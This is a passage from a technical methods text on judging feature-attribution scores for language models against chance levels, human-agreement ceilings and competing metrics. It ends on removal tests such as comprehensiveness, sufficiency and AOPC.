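Matching can also remove agreement that a study should keep. If a model relies more on early words when it summarises, a faithful attribution should reflect that. It makes sense to report how far agreement exceeds chance under both free and matched shuffling. The difference between the two shows how much of the agreement could be due to position or word type.

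### Why summed attention favours early words

Position matters most for attention-based attributions. Zhou and colleagues scored each token by adding up the attention it received from all other positions. In a left-to-right model, a token can receive attention only from itself and later tokens, so the first of eight tokens can receive it from eight positions and the last from only one.

Suppose a head has no preference at all and each position i divides its attention equally among the i words up to and including itself. Word j then receives

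Sⱼ = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n.

Suppose an attention head divides each word's attention equally between that word and all earlier ones. In an eight-word text, the first word then receives a total of 2.72 and the last receives 0.125, a ratio of about 22. In an 80-word text, the first ten words receive 38% of all attention, although the weights don't depend on what any word means.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, prove a more general version. They assume that the numbers from which a head computes its attention are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. All the words that a position can attend to then have the same expected weight, and

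E[Sⱼ₊₁ − Sⱼ] = −E[aⱼⱼ],

where aⱼⱼ is the attention that word j pays to itself. This is always positive, so the expected total falls with every step to the right. Real heads violate the assumption, but the bias shows up in practice. Gu and colleagues wanted to decide which tokens a model could drop from memory. With summed attention from one Llama 2 head on a text of 3,600 tokens, the rule mostly dropped those after position 1,500.

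Dividing each total by the number of positions that contributed to it reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the eight-word text, the first word would still average 0.34 and the last 0.125, because early positions divide their attention among fewer words. Gu and colleagues instead add up attention only from the most recent positions, so that every earlier word's total has the same number of terms.

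Depth adds a further lean towards the start. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates how much each part of a prompt influences the output if every layer simply averages over all earlier positions. With one layer, the influence is even. With H layers it is proportional to

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!,

where x is the position in the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. By this formula, the first tenth of the prompt has 33% of the influence with two layers and 60% with three. The calculation leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's own representation past a layer, so it overstates the effect in a real model. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also proves that the bias towards early positions grows with depth, whatever the text is about, and that limiting attention to a window of recent tokens weakens it.

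News articles usually put the main facts first. A head that favours early words regardless of content can therefore match a news reference better than random order does. If the chance level came from free shuffling, this would look like evidence that the head tracks importance. Shuffling only within bands of position avoids that. Sⱼ itself can also serve as a baseline attribution, with positions counted from the start of the whole prompt, including the instruction to summarise.

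In the small Llama model that Zhou and colleagues studied, 505 of 512 attention heads had an nDCG@10 of at least 0.5 on dialogues. Random order would score about 0.35, so chance can't explain this result, but it seems unlikely that nearly every head specialises in finding important words. A tendency that most heads share, such as scoring early words higher, could produce the same pattern. A position-matched baseline would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for word position.

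### Simple heuristics and untrained networks

A heuristic baseline is a cheap way of scoring words without the model. Zhou and colleagues implemented three for summarisation:

- The first-words baseline cuts the document off after 10, 20 and so on up to 100 words and scores words by how often they occur in these ten openings. If each opening counts once, a word that first occurs in position 25 scores 0.8.
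- The word-frequency baseline counts how often a word occurs in the document and divides by the count of the most frequent word.
- TextRank links words that occur near each other and gives a high score to those with links to other high-scoring words.

Baselines that score words by position or frequency are informative, since early and frequently repeated words often matter. An attribution that fails to beat them may still be faithful if the model relies on the same cues. But a researcher who claims that an attribution reveals something about the model's judgement should be able to show that it provides information a word count doesn't. For reading times, the equivalent baseline is word length.

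A network with random weights gives another zero point. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found apparent brain responses with standard analysis methods. The paper repeats the exercise with an untrained BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's internal values correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual significance level, before any correction for the number of tests. A simple classifier using the model's internal values also predicted sentiment to some extent.

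To use this baseline for word importance, a researcher replaces the model's weights with random ones, computes the attribution in the same way and compares it with the original reference. The reference has to stay the same because a random network can't write summaries. Repeating this with several sets of random weights shows how much the baseline varies. Zhou and colleagues used this baseline for *probes*, small networks trained to predict summary persistence from a model's internal values. They trained the same probes on models with random weights to check that the probes' results depended at least partly on what the original model had learned.

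A network with random weights still keeps different words apart and reads from left to right, so its attribution can reflect word identity and position. That makes it a more demanding baseline than shuffled scores. The salmon paper argues that the hard cases are effects that look large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. It also suggests milder versions, such as randomising one block of layers or using a checkpoint from early in training, to help find which part of the network or stage of training the result depends on.

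### Agreement between readers as a ceiling

When the reference comes from human readers, a natural ceiling is how well two readers agree, measured in the same way as the agreement between the attribution and a reader.

In the study by Nakayashiki and Watanabe, the excess agreement between two readers was low, at 0.040 of the selection, or about 0.6 of 14 sentences in the median document. The readers had no instructions and highlighted text for their own purposes, so excess agreement would probably be higher among annotators working on a shared task.

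Models agreed with each other much more than readers did. The median excess over all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 it was 0.203. Pairs of the smallest models had an excess of 0.041, about the same as pairs of readers. Some of the difference comes from the procedure, which kept each model's top-ranked sentences but randomly removed sentences from readers who had marked too many. When the researchers applied the same random cut to the two leading models, their lead over readers fell from 0.163 to 0.082.

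A model's agreement with readers can exceed 0.040. Each reader's choices contain some individual quirks, so a method that captures what readers have in common can match a new reader better than another individual does. Nakayashiki and Watanabe argued in an earlier version that 0.040 was the maximum, but later found that this was wrong.

Suppose two references are equally noisy measurements of the same true word scores, with independent errors, and their Pearson correlation is r. An attribution that matched the true scores exactly would correlate with each reference at √r. For example, if two readers' scores correlate at 0.36, the ceiling for an attribution is 0.6.

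Comparing each reader with the consensus of the others gives a better estimate of the ceiling. On the 71 documents with at least three suitable readers, the excess was 0.036 between two individuals and 0.050 between one reader and the consensus of the rest. The excess rose as more readers contributed to the consensus and levelled off at about 0.056 with six. Only 15 documents had enough readers to measure this trend, so the 0.056 figure is uncertain.

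The best of the 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.047, or 84% of that ceiling, and the median model reached 37%. The best of 18 scores is likely to include some luck. The researchers later tested four newer models, all from OpenAI, which scored between 0.029 and 0.042, so none of them came near the ceiling either.

When the reference is a model's behaviour, a researcher can estimate the ceiling by running the model again. For example, the researcher can generate a second set of ten summaries, compute summary persistence from each set and compare the two. Models differ in how consistent their output is. The excess agreement between two runs of the same prompt was 0.272 for GPT-5.4 and 0.101 for GPT-4o. An attribution for a model like GPT-4o could therefore look poor mainly because the reference is noisy.

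### Correcting a score for chance

The simplest correction assumes a ceiling of 1. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

to compare tests with different numbers of answer options. Agreement of 70% becomes 0.4 on a test with two options, where chance is 50%, and 0.6 on a test with four, where chance is 25%. A negative value means worse than chance. Applied to the 0.769 of Zhou and colleagues, with the illustrative chance level of 0.35, the formula gives about 0.64.

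Cohen's kappa works in the same way for two people who label the same items, but the chance level is harder to estimate when they mark phrases. People usually mark several neighbouring words together, while plain shuffling scatters the marks over the text. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a random model that moves whole phrases. It keeps the number and length of each person's phrases and makes every possible placement equally likely.

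One of their examples is the sentence "I visited the NIH campus in MD". One annotator marks "the NIH campus" and "MD", and the other marks "the NIH campus in MD". The token F1 between the two annotations is 0.889. If we place the first annotator's four marks and the second's five independently at random over the seven words, the expected F1 is 0.635. The chance-corrected F1 is then 0.70, the same as Cohen's kappa for these words. If we randomly place whole phrases instead, the expected F1 rises to 0.689, because a five-word phrase in a seven-word sentence always covers the middle three words. The chance-corrected F1 falls to 0.64.

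The researchers didn't use Krippendorff's alpha, the main earlier family of measures for this purpose, because it includes disagreements about stretches of text that nobody considers relevant. These can dominate the result when relevant phrases are rare. The researchers also prove that chance agreement becomes negligible in long texts with few marks. A reference that marks three words in 300 may therefore not need a correction for chance, but one that marks a third of a short review does.

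Choosing the maximum in the formula takes as much care as choosing the chance level. In the example above, one annotator marked four words and the other five, so the highest F1 they could have reached is 0.889. With that as the maximum, their corrected agreement is 1. Lippitt and colleagues describe both this convention and setting the maximum to 1, which gives a perfect score only to identical marks. Using the highest attainable value removes the penalty for marking different numbers of words.

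For recall, the choice of maximum can make the same score look very poor or excellent. The previous section reported a recall@1 of 0.060, and chance recall@1 is about 0.012 for an 82-word dialogue. The corrected score is about 0.05 with a maximum of 1, but 0.98 with the attainable maximum of about 0.061.

### Placing a score between chance and ceiling

Using both reference points gives

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance),

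which is 0 at the chance level and 1 at the ceiling. It also works for divergences, where lower is better. The formula makes results from different texts and measures look comparable, but it has several weaknesses.

The choice of zero point can reverse a ranking. Attribution A has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.150. The flattened attribution from the previous section, which had every word in the right order but spread the importance too evenly, has a divergence of 0.116, so it is closer to the reference. If each attribution's own shuffled scores set the zero point, it is 0.91 for A and 0.46 for the flattened one. With a ceiling of 0, the rescaled scores are then 0.84 for A and 0.75 for the flattened one, so A ranks higher. If a flat attribution sets the zero point for both, the rescaled scores are 0.60 and 0.69, and the flattened one ranks higher.

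The rescaled score is unstable when the gap between chance and ceiling is small. Nakayashiki and Watanabe give a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.063 for the agreement between a reader and the consensus of the others. The best model would score 131% with the lower end as the ceiling and 75% with the upper end, before allowing for any uncertainty in the model's own score. A single text can also distort the average of a whole dataset. If chance is 0.50 on that text, the ceiling is 0.51 and the attribution scores 0.56, its rescaled score is 6.

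Averaging before rescaling is safer than rescaling each text first, but the two can give different results. Suppose an attribution scores 0.6 on a text where chance is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.6, and 0.5 on another where chance is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.8. The rescaled scores are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Rescaling the averages gives (0.55 − 0.35)/(0.70 − 0.35), or 0.57. A paper should state which method it uses and report the raw score, chance level and ceiling alongside the rescaled score, so that readers can redo the calculation.

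### Counting texts instead of words

The 819 dialogues of Zhou and colleagues contain more than 60,000 words, but those words aren't independent pieces of evidence. Words in the same text share a topic and a writer, and their importance scores depend on one another because a short summary that keeps one word has less room for the rest. Treating the words as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is.

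The usual remedy is to compute one score per text and then *bootstrap* over texts. The researcher randomly draws as many texts as the dataset contains, with replacement, averages their scores and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form a 95% confidence interval. For a rescaled score, each round should also recompute the chance level and the ceiling, since both are estimates. When two attributions are compared on the same texts, the researcher should compute the difference between their scores on each text and bootstrap those differences.

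Texts may not be independent either. Nakayashiki and Watanabe drew whole websites instead of single documents, because pages from one site tend to resemble each other. They couldn't tell whether the same person had marked several documents, so they warn that their intervals for readers are probably too narrow. As a check that needs no interval, they counted the documents on which the two leading models agreed with each other more than two readers did, and found 79 of 90.

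Averaging over many texts makes random variation small. In the illustrative 80-word text, nDCG@10 has a standard deviation of about 0.10 over random orders. The standard deviation falls to about 0.003 for an average over 819 such texts.

Picking the best of many candidates on a single text can be misleading. If 512 heads ranked the words of that 80-word text at random, the best would be expected to reach an nDCG@10 of about 0.65. To allow for this, a researcher can choose the best head on half of the texts and report its score on the other half. If there are too few texts to split, the researcher can instead shuffle every head's scores in each round of the permutation procedure and record the best result.

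## When measures disagree

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion as well as its numbers. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 show how this happens with small classifiers. A larger 2026 study of summarisation shows that the problem remains even when researchers try many measures.

### Rank correlation and unimportant words

In the dispute over attention, researchers judged an attribution by how well its ranking of the words correlated with the rankings from other methods. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested whether those other methods agreed with each other. They compared attention with five newer methods on a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions, and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The models classified film reviews or judged pairs of sentences. The researchers computed Kendall's τ over all tokens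 for 500 texts from each of five datasets and averaged the results.

The methods agreed little on DistilBERT. Only two pairs had an average τ above 0.29, and in both pairs one method extends the other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same Shapley values, yet their average τ on short film reviews was 0.04, compared with 0.81 on the BiLSTM. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods.

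One of their examples shows a weakness of τ itself. Almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically" in a film review, and the heatmaps looked alike, but the average τ was only 0.01. Suppose two methods agree on the most important of 20 words and order the other 19 at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, the 19 that include the top word have the same order in both rankings, and the other 171 cancel out on average, so the expected τ is 19/190, or 0.10. In a text of n words it is 2/n, so two methods can agree on the word a reader would notice first and still have a τ close to zero.

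### Pearson correlation as an alternative

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) argues that Pearson correlation is a better measure for this purpose. Its toy example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives the first six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06, and gives "great" 1.00. Another reverses the first six scores and gives "great" 0.80. Kendall's τ is −0.43 because the two methods rank 15 of the 21 word pairs in opposite order, but Pearson correlation is 0.99.

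Jukić and colleagues compared four attribution methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, using four datasets. Pearson correlation was never lower than τ. For Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP on DistilBERT, for example, τ ranged from 0.29 to 0.42 and Pearson correlation from 0.54 to 0.71. They took the higher values as a sign that τ had penalised small differences too harshly, and called the Pearson values a better estimate of agreement.

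The higher values alone don't support that conclusion, because the two measures use their scales differently. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, then

τ = (2/π) arcsin r.

By this formula, a Pearson correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a τ of 0.44, although both numbers describe the same relationship. When the BiLSTM classified sentences as subjective or objective, the Pearson correlation between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients was 0.64 and τ was 0.43, close to the predicted value. On long film reviews, the Pearson correlation was 0.60 and τ was 0.28, well below the predicted 0.41. The extra gap could come from noise in the order of many unimportant words, as Jukić and colleagues suspected. Attribution scores aren't normally distributed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the increase from τ to Pearson is only a change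 of scale.

The toy example also shows how a single large score can dominate Pearson correlation, which is 0.99 with "great" and −1 without it. The 0.99 is sensible if only the top word matters, but misleading if a second word matters too. Suppose one method scores the words in "The film is not that great" as 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.30, 0.03 and 1.00, and another gives the same scores except for 0.02 on "not". Their Pearson correlation is still 0.96, although the second method has missed the word that reverses the meaning.

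In one part of the study, the finding depended on the choice of measure. Jukić and colleagues tested whether two changes to training made attribution methods agree more. One, called *conicity*, penalises a model when its internal representations of the words in a text all point in nearly the same direction. The table gives the average agreement over all pairs of methods for the BiLSTM, with and without this penalty.

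| Dataset | τ, standard | τ, conicity | Pearson, standard | Pearson, conicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Short film reviews | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Types of question | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Long film reviews | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

On the subjective or objective sentences, conicity lowers agreement measured by τ but raises agreement measured by Pearson correlation. On long film reviews, it does the opposite. Jukić and colleagues wrote that both of their training changes had a positive effect under both measures, which fits the middle two rows but not the first and last, where the differences are between 0.04 and 0.08. Some of these differences may come from variation between training runs.

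Neely and colleagues say in a footnote that they also tried Spearman and Pearson correlations and got similar results. The later study by Jukić and colleagues is compatible with this. For DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT, it found Pearson correlations of 0.20 to 0.27 and a τ of 0.10 to 0.13, so agreement between the two methods is weak under either measure.

In at least one case, the experimental set-up made a bigger difference than the measure. For the same two methods on a BiLSTM that classified short film reviews, Neely and colleagues report a τ of 0.87 and Jukić and colleagues a τ of 0.35. Both teams used the same architecture and took their data splits from the same earlier study, but they started from different word vectors and trained their own models. The difference of 0.52 between their results is much larger than the 0.19 between τ and Pearson correlation in the later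 study.

### The number of words compared

Comparing only the top k words also removes the noise from unimportant ones, but the result depends on k. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied this by applying six attribution methods to a DistilBERT model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. At least three people had marked the important words in each text.

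Their measure, *agreement@k*, starts by giving each word a relevance score, which is the share of methods that place it in their top k. It then averages this score over all words that are in at least one top-k list. For two methods that share m of their top k words, the formula simplifies to

agreement@k = k / (2k − m).

If two methods share two of their top four words, agreement@4 is 4/6, or 0.67. If they share none, it is 4/8, so the lowest possible value for two methods is 0.5. The chance level rises with k. The texts had 21 tokens on average, and two random selections of four tokens from a text of that length share 0.76 tokens on average, for an agreement of about 0.55. Two random selections of ten share 4.8, for an agreement of about 0.66. When k reaches the length of the text, any two methods agree perfectly.

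With a fixed k, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both hide parts of the input, agreed most with each other and matched the human marks better than the gradient methods did. Integrated Gradients and the related method Gradient × Input agreed least with the others. Kamp and colleagues then set k separately for each text, as the number of words that scored above the average and above both of their neighbours. The average k was 7.3 for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for the version of SHAP. With this rule, the methods that had done best with a fixed k no longer did better than the others.

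So a recommendation to use LIME or SHAP because they agree best with people would depend on the rule for choosing k. Kamp and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed on whether these methods or gradient methods match human marks better. They suggest that differences in task, data and model contributed to the disagreement, and argue that researchers had largely neglected the effect of k.

It is less clear that the variable k selects better words. It raised the agreement of Gradient × Input with other methods by 0.10 compared with k = 1, by only 0.02 compared with k = 4, and not at all compared with a fixed k above 5. A rule that simply selected more words would produce much the same pattern.

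Attempts to reduce disagreement can have the same problem. In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) added up the word scores within each sentence and compared the top k sentences from four attribution methods. On a sample of 500 BBC articles, attention and DeepLIFT shared 75% of their top 11 sentences. In an article with 20 sentences, two random selections of 11 would share 55% on average.

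To reduce the disagreement, Aswani and Shetty grouped each article's sentences by meaning and explained each group separately. They report that disagreement fell significantly. Some of this reduction would occur even with random scores, because each group has fewer sentences to choose from. Two random selections of two sentences overlap by 10% on average when drawn from 20 sentences, and by 40% when drawn from five. We would need the chance level for each group to tell how much grouping by meaning reduced disagreement beyond this effect.

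### The summarisation study under two measures

Zhou and colleagues tried 14 measures, more than most studies. They tested two Llama models, four Qwen models and one DeepSeek model. Each of the seven models wrote ten summaries of each text in a set of 3,000 English news articles, 819 chat dialogues and 100 French call-centre dialogues, for a total of 274,330 summaries. The researchers scored each word by its summary persistence.

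The paper reports mainly Spearman correlation and nDCG@10, and says its findings are "qualitatively robust to the choice of metric". The appendices repeat the main analyses with one or the other of these. They give the other 12 measures only for the best attention head of one model, so readers can check the claim mostly for the two main measures. The claim holds better for some findings than for others.

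#### Similarity between models

Zhou and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of models as 1 minus the Spearman correlation between their scores, averaged over documents. They used these distances to draw a map on which similar models are close together. The language models formed one group, away from the first-words, word-frequency and TextRank baselines, and the scores based on human summaries fell in between. Models from the same family tended to be closer together than models of similar size, and this pattern was clearer on news than on dialogues.

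Replacing Spearman correlation with nDCG@10 made the families easier to tell apart. It also widened the gap between the language models and the baselines, except for the first-words baseline. The human summaries stayed between those two groups. The grouping by family is therefore one of the better supported findings, although it rests on only two families because DeepSeek contributed a single model. A flat map also can't reproduce all the distances between models exactly.

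The models differ in how concentrated their distributions are, which neither measure was designed to compare. Zhou and colleagues measured concentration with entropy, which is higher when importance is spread over more words. On news, average entropy ranged from 6.52 bits for DeepSeek to 7.28 bits for the smallest Qwen model, equivalent to spreading importance evenly over 92 and 155 words. Spearman correlation doesn't measure this difference. Jensen-Shannon divergence would include it, so a map based on that divergence might look different.

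#### Attention heads

The two measures support different conclusions about attention. On the chat dialogues, 505 of the small Llama model's 512 heads reached an nDCG@10 of 0.5, with little variation between dialogues, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that attention alone can predict a good deal about the summaries. By Spearman correlation, however, heads in the early layers of the models had almost no relation to summary persistence, and only certain heads in the middle and late layers reached about 0.4. In the appendix, the researchers therefore attribute the match to specialised heads rather than to attention as a whole.

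By nDCG@10, nearly every head seems to track importance, but by Spearman correlation only a few do. The paper gives no chance level for attention heads, but it does report scores for TextRank, which doesn't use the language model. On the same dialogues and for the same Llama model, TextRank has an nDCG@10 of 0.536 and a Spearman correlation of only 0.130. An nDCG@10 of 0.5 is therefore a low threshold, and the count of 505 heads is weak evidence that most heads track importance.

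TextRank's results on other texts differ even more between the two measures. On news, its nDCG@10 was between 0.42 and 0.45, depending on the model, while its Spearman correlation was between −0.13 and −0.19. On the French dialogues, the correlation fell as low as −0.35. Taken literally, a negative correlation means that TextRank orders the words worse than a random ranking would.

The choice of words to compare may explain part of this. Suppose two unrelated methods each score 100 of the 300 words in a text and give the rest zero. About 33 words get a score from both. The correlation between the methods is zero over all 300 words. But if the comparison covers only the 167 words that at least one method scored, most of the words scored by one method have a zero from the other. If each method gives all its 100 words the same score, the correlation is then −0.67. Zhou and colleagues compared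 TextRank with the summaries over a combined vocabulary of this general kind. If that vocabulary left out words that neither side had scored, zero would not be the right chance level for the Spearman correlation.

#### Probes

The probes that Zhou and colleagues trained to predict summary persistence are the best controlled part of the study. On English texts, probes that used the real models scored about 0.1 to 0.2 higher on nDCG@10 than probes that used models with random weights, and they also beat TextRank. The gap between real and random weights was smaller on the French dialogues.

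The researchers also used the probes to find which layers contain the most information about importance. Under both measures, the best layer was usually in the middle or later part of the network. The choice of layer made a clear difference to nDCG@10 on all three datasets. It made a large difference to Spearman correlation on news, but little on either set of dialogues. The evidence that certain layers hold more of this information is therefore good for news and weaker for dialogue.

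Importance is also far more predictable in dialogues than in news. The table gives the results for probes that used all of a model's layers at once.

| Model | Spearman, news | Spearman, dialogues | nDCG@10, news | nDCG@10, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.664 | 0.580 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 0.733 | 0.828 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.636 | 0.715 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
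| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.643 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.648 | 0.739 | 0.818 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.639 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.822 |

Dialogues are more predictable than news for five of the six models by Spearman correlation, but for only three by nDCG@10, where their lead is never more than 0.024. The chance level of nDCG@10 is also higher on dialogues, so correcting for it would favour news further. These probes support the claim that the order of all words is easier to predict in dialogues, but not the claim that the top ten words are easier to predict.

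The measure also affects how models compare. On dialogues, the smallest Llama model has a much lower Spearman correlation than the smallest Qwen model (0.580 versus 0.715) but a slightly higher nDCG@10.

### Choosing a measure by how much it varies

Zhou and colleagues had no theory to tell them which of the 14 measures to prefer, so they compared the measures empirically. They used each one to compare the models' importance distributions with the words in human summaries, and then applied two criteria:

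- *Discrimination* is the standard deviation of a measure's scores across models. A high value is supposed to mean that the measure can tell better models from worse ones.
- *Sensitivity* is the range of scores that occurred, divided by the range that is possible in theory. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that the measure makes use of its whole scale.

A composite score averages the two after normalisation. The table gives the composite scores and ranks that the paper reports for five measures.

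| Measure | News | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.864 (1st) | 0.816 (3rd) |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.748 (2nd) | not given |
| Spearman correlation | 0.746 (3rd) | 0.706 (8th) |
| nDCG@10 | 0.704 (5th) | 0.754 (4th) |
| Jaccard@15 | not given | 0.965 (1st) |

Zhou and colleagues chose Spearman correlation and nDCG@10, although neither came first on either dataset. They chose them because the two complement each other, with Spearman correlation covering the order of all words and nDCG@10 covering the top ten, and because both had a sensitivity above 0.85 on news and on dialogues. They kept Rényi divergence as a secondary measure because it has no upper limit, which makes its values harder to interpret.

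The argument that the two measures complement each other is sound and doesn't depend on the composite scores, which are a poor basis for choosing a measure.

A measure can have high sensitivity because its scores are noisy. On news, nDCG@10 had a sensitivity of 1.00, so its scores ranged from 0 to 1. These must be scores for single documents, because no model would average 0 over 3,000 articles while another averaged 1. The range depends only on the two most extreme documents, so it can grow but not shrink as a study adds documents. Short texts also produce more extreme correlations by chance, so noise alone could explain why the sensitivity of Spearman correlation was higher on dialogues (1.00) than on news (0.86).

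Sensitivity also has no clear meaning for a measure without an upper limit. The Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergences can be infinite, so there is no theoretical range to divide by. Any composite score for them must use some substitute for that range. The paper doesn't specify one, yet these two divergences rank highest on news.

Discrimination has a similar problem with units. Reporting a divergence in bits instead of nats multiplies its standard deviation by 1.44 without changing which model does better. Whether this affects the composite score depends on how the researchers normalised it.

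Random noise matters less for discrimination, provided that the standard deviation is taken across the models' average scores, because noise in single documents mostly cancels out over hundreds of them. But models also differ in ways unrelated to the quality of their choices. Some write more than the prompt asks for, which changes how many words score above zero. If some models were wordier than others, a measure that only counted the words in a summary would discriminate very well between them without measuring agreement.

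The main weakness of both criteria is that they test whether a measure's scores vary, but not whether they vary for the right reason. The measures' ranking also changed between datasets, with Spearman correlation falling from third to eighth, so a researcher with a new dataset could not rely on either ranking.

A more direct test is to start with a known reference and damage it in controlled steps. For example, a researcher could swap the scores of two top words, then four, then six, and check that measured agreement falls each time. Swapping the scores of unimportant words in the same way would show how much errors that don't matter for the question affect the measure. This test doesn't require true importance scores, but the researcher has to decide in advance which errors matter.

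### How much overlap counts as distinct

A conclusion can also depend on a single measure of overlap, as in one comparison of language models with the human brain. When people and a model read the same story, a simple formula can predict part of the readers' brain activity from the model's internal values. Researchers call the accuracy of this prediction *brain alignment*. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) asked which words of the story brain alignment depends on, and whether the model uses the same words to predict the next word.

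They used brain scans of eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter book, and five language models with one to two billion parameters. For each point in the story, they computed two attributions with Integrated Gradients, one for predicting brain activity and one for predicting the next word. For each attribution, they took the smallest set of words that held t% of it, and measured the overlap between the two sets with Jaccard similarity.

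For t up to 10%, the overlap was only about 0.1 to 0.2, and Proietti and colleagues concluded that the two tasks rely on largely distinct words. As a baseline, they drew 100 pairs of random word sets of the same sizes. The random overlap was close to zero for small t, and the real overlap was 1.5 to 2 times the random one for t up to 80%. The same pattern appeared with two other attribution methods and in a second set of brain scans.

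An overlap of 0.1 to 0.2 is higher than it sounds. If the two sets are equally large, a Jaccard similarity of J means they share 2J/(1 + J) of their words, or 18% for 0.1 and 33% for 0.2. If the sets differ in size, the highest possible value is below 1. For example, a set of five words and a set of 20 can't have an overlap above 0.25, even if the larger set contains the smaller. The two tasks spread their attributions over different numbers of words, so this limit probably lowered some of the values.

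The random baseline shows that the overlap is higher than chance, but "largely distinct" means that the overlap is low, which can only be judged against a ceiling. One possible ceiling is the overlap between two attribution methods applied to the same task. If Integrated Gradients and another method shared only 0.3 of their top words for next-word prediction, an overlap of 0.2 between the tasks would look quite high.

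Some of the overlap above chance could also come from word position alone, because both tasks gave a lot of weight to the most recent words and the random sets matched the real ones only in size. A position-matched baseline would show how much.

### Reporting results from several measures

A study can't avoid choosing a measure, but it can show how much depends on the choice. The following procedure does this without requiring agreement on a single best measure:

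1. Before computing any scores, write down the claim and one main measure that fits it. Include the settings that can change the result, such as k, the treatment of ties and zeros, and the list of words to compare.
2. Choose a few alternatives that an informed critic might prefer, and write these down too.
3. Compute the chance level and a confidence interval for every measure on the same texts.
4. Report all the results, and state for each claim whether it holds under all the measures, some of them or only one.

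Choosing the main measure in advance prevents researchers from picking the one with the most attractive result. If two attributions do not really differ, and a researcher compares them on 14 independent measures at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result is 51%. Real measures are correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

The alternative measures should assess different kinds of agreement. Precision@k and Jaccard@k, for example, are nearly duplicates. A better set is a rank correlation, a measure of agreement on the top words, and a measure that compares the sizes of the scores, such as a divergence, as long as each fits the claim. If the sizes of the scores aren't meaningful, there is no reason to include a divergence.

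The second training change that Jukić and colleagues tested, called *tying*, keeps each word's internal representation close to the one with which it entered the network. Tying raised agreement between attribution methods for both models on all four datasets under both reported measures, τ and Pearson correlation, so a reader can accept this result without first deciding which measure is better. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, τ rose from 0.15 to 0.33 and Pearson correlation from 0.28 to 0.60.

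Other claims hold under only one measure. Zhou and colleagues compared a probe that used all layers of their smallest Llama model with one that used the best single layer, both on dialogues. Using all layers was slightly better by Spearman correlation (0.58 compared with 0.56) but slightly worse by nDCG@10 (0.80 compared with 0.81). These differences are small and in opposite directions, so the fair conclusion is that the study found no clear difference.

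The same procedure works for choices other than the measure. Proietti and colleagues found that in one model, Llama 3.2 1B, importance rose and fell repeatedly with distance from the latest word. This odd pattern appeared with two attribution methods but disappeared when they used a third method, shorter passages or the second set of brain scans. They reported all these results and concluded that the pattern was not a stable feature of the model.

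When measures disagree, it is usually better to narrow the claim until it fits all the results. Counting the measures on each side is a poor way to settle the matter, because they may measure different things. In the summarisation study, a narrower claim would be that a few attention heads in the middle and late layers rank words somewhat as the summaries do.

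## Tests that need no reference distribution

A removal test deletes or masks the words with the highest importance scores and measures how much the model's output changes. Researchers use such tests to judge faithfulness without a reference distribution, checking the scores against the change in output instead of a second set of scores. The result still depends on which words they remove, what, if anything, they replace them with, and how they combine the changes into one number.

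### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve

The ERASER datasets came with two removal measures that have since become standard for text. Let s(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted class for text x, and let R be the set of words that the attribution ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means that the removed words were ones the model relied on. Lower sufficiency is better because a small drop means that the selected words alone can support the prediction.

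Suppose a classifier calls the review "A superb, moving film" positive with a probability of 0.95, and an attribution ranks the words, from most to least important, as "superb", "moving", "film", "a". Without the top two words, the probability falls to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. With only those two words, the probability is 0.93, so sufficiency is 0.02.

Selecting two words was arbitrary. The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, avoids that choice by removing the words one after another, in the order of the attribution, and averaging the drops:

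AOPC = (1/N) Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top i words)], for i = 1 to N.

| Words removed so far | Probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| superb, moving | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| superb, moving, film | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| all four | 0.50 | 0.45 |

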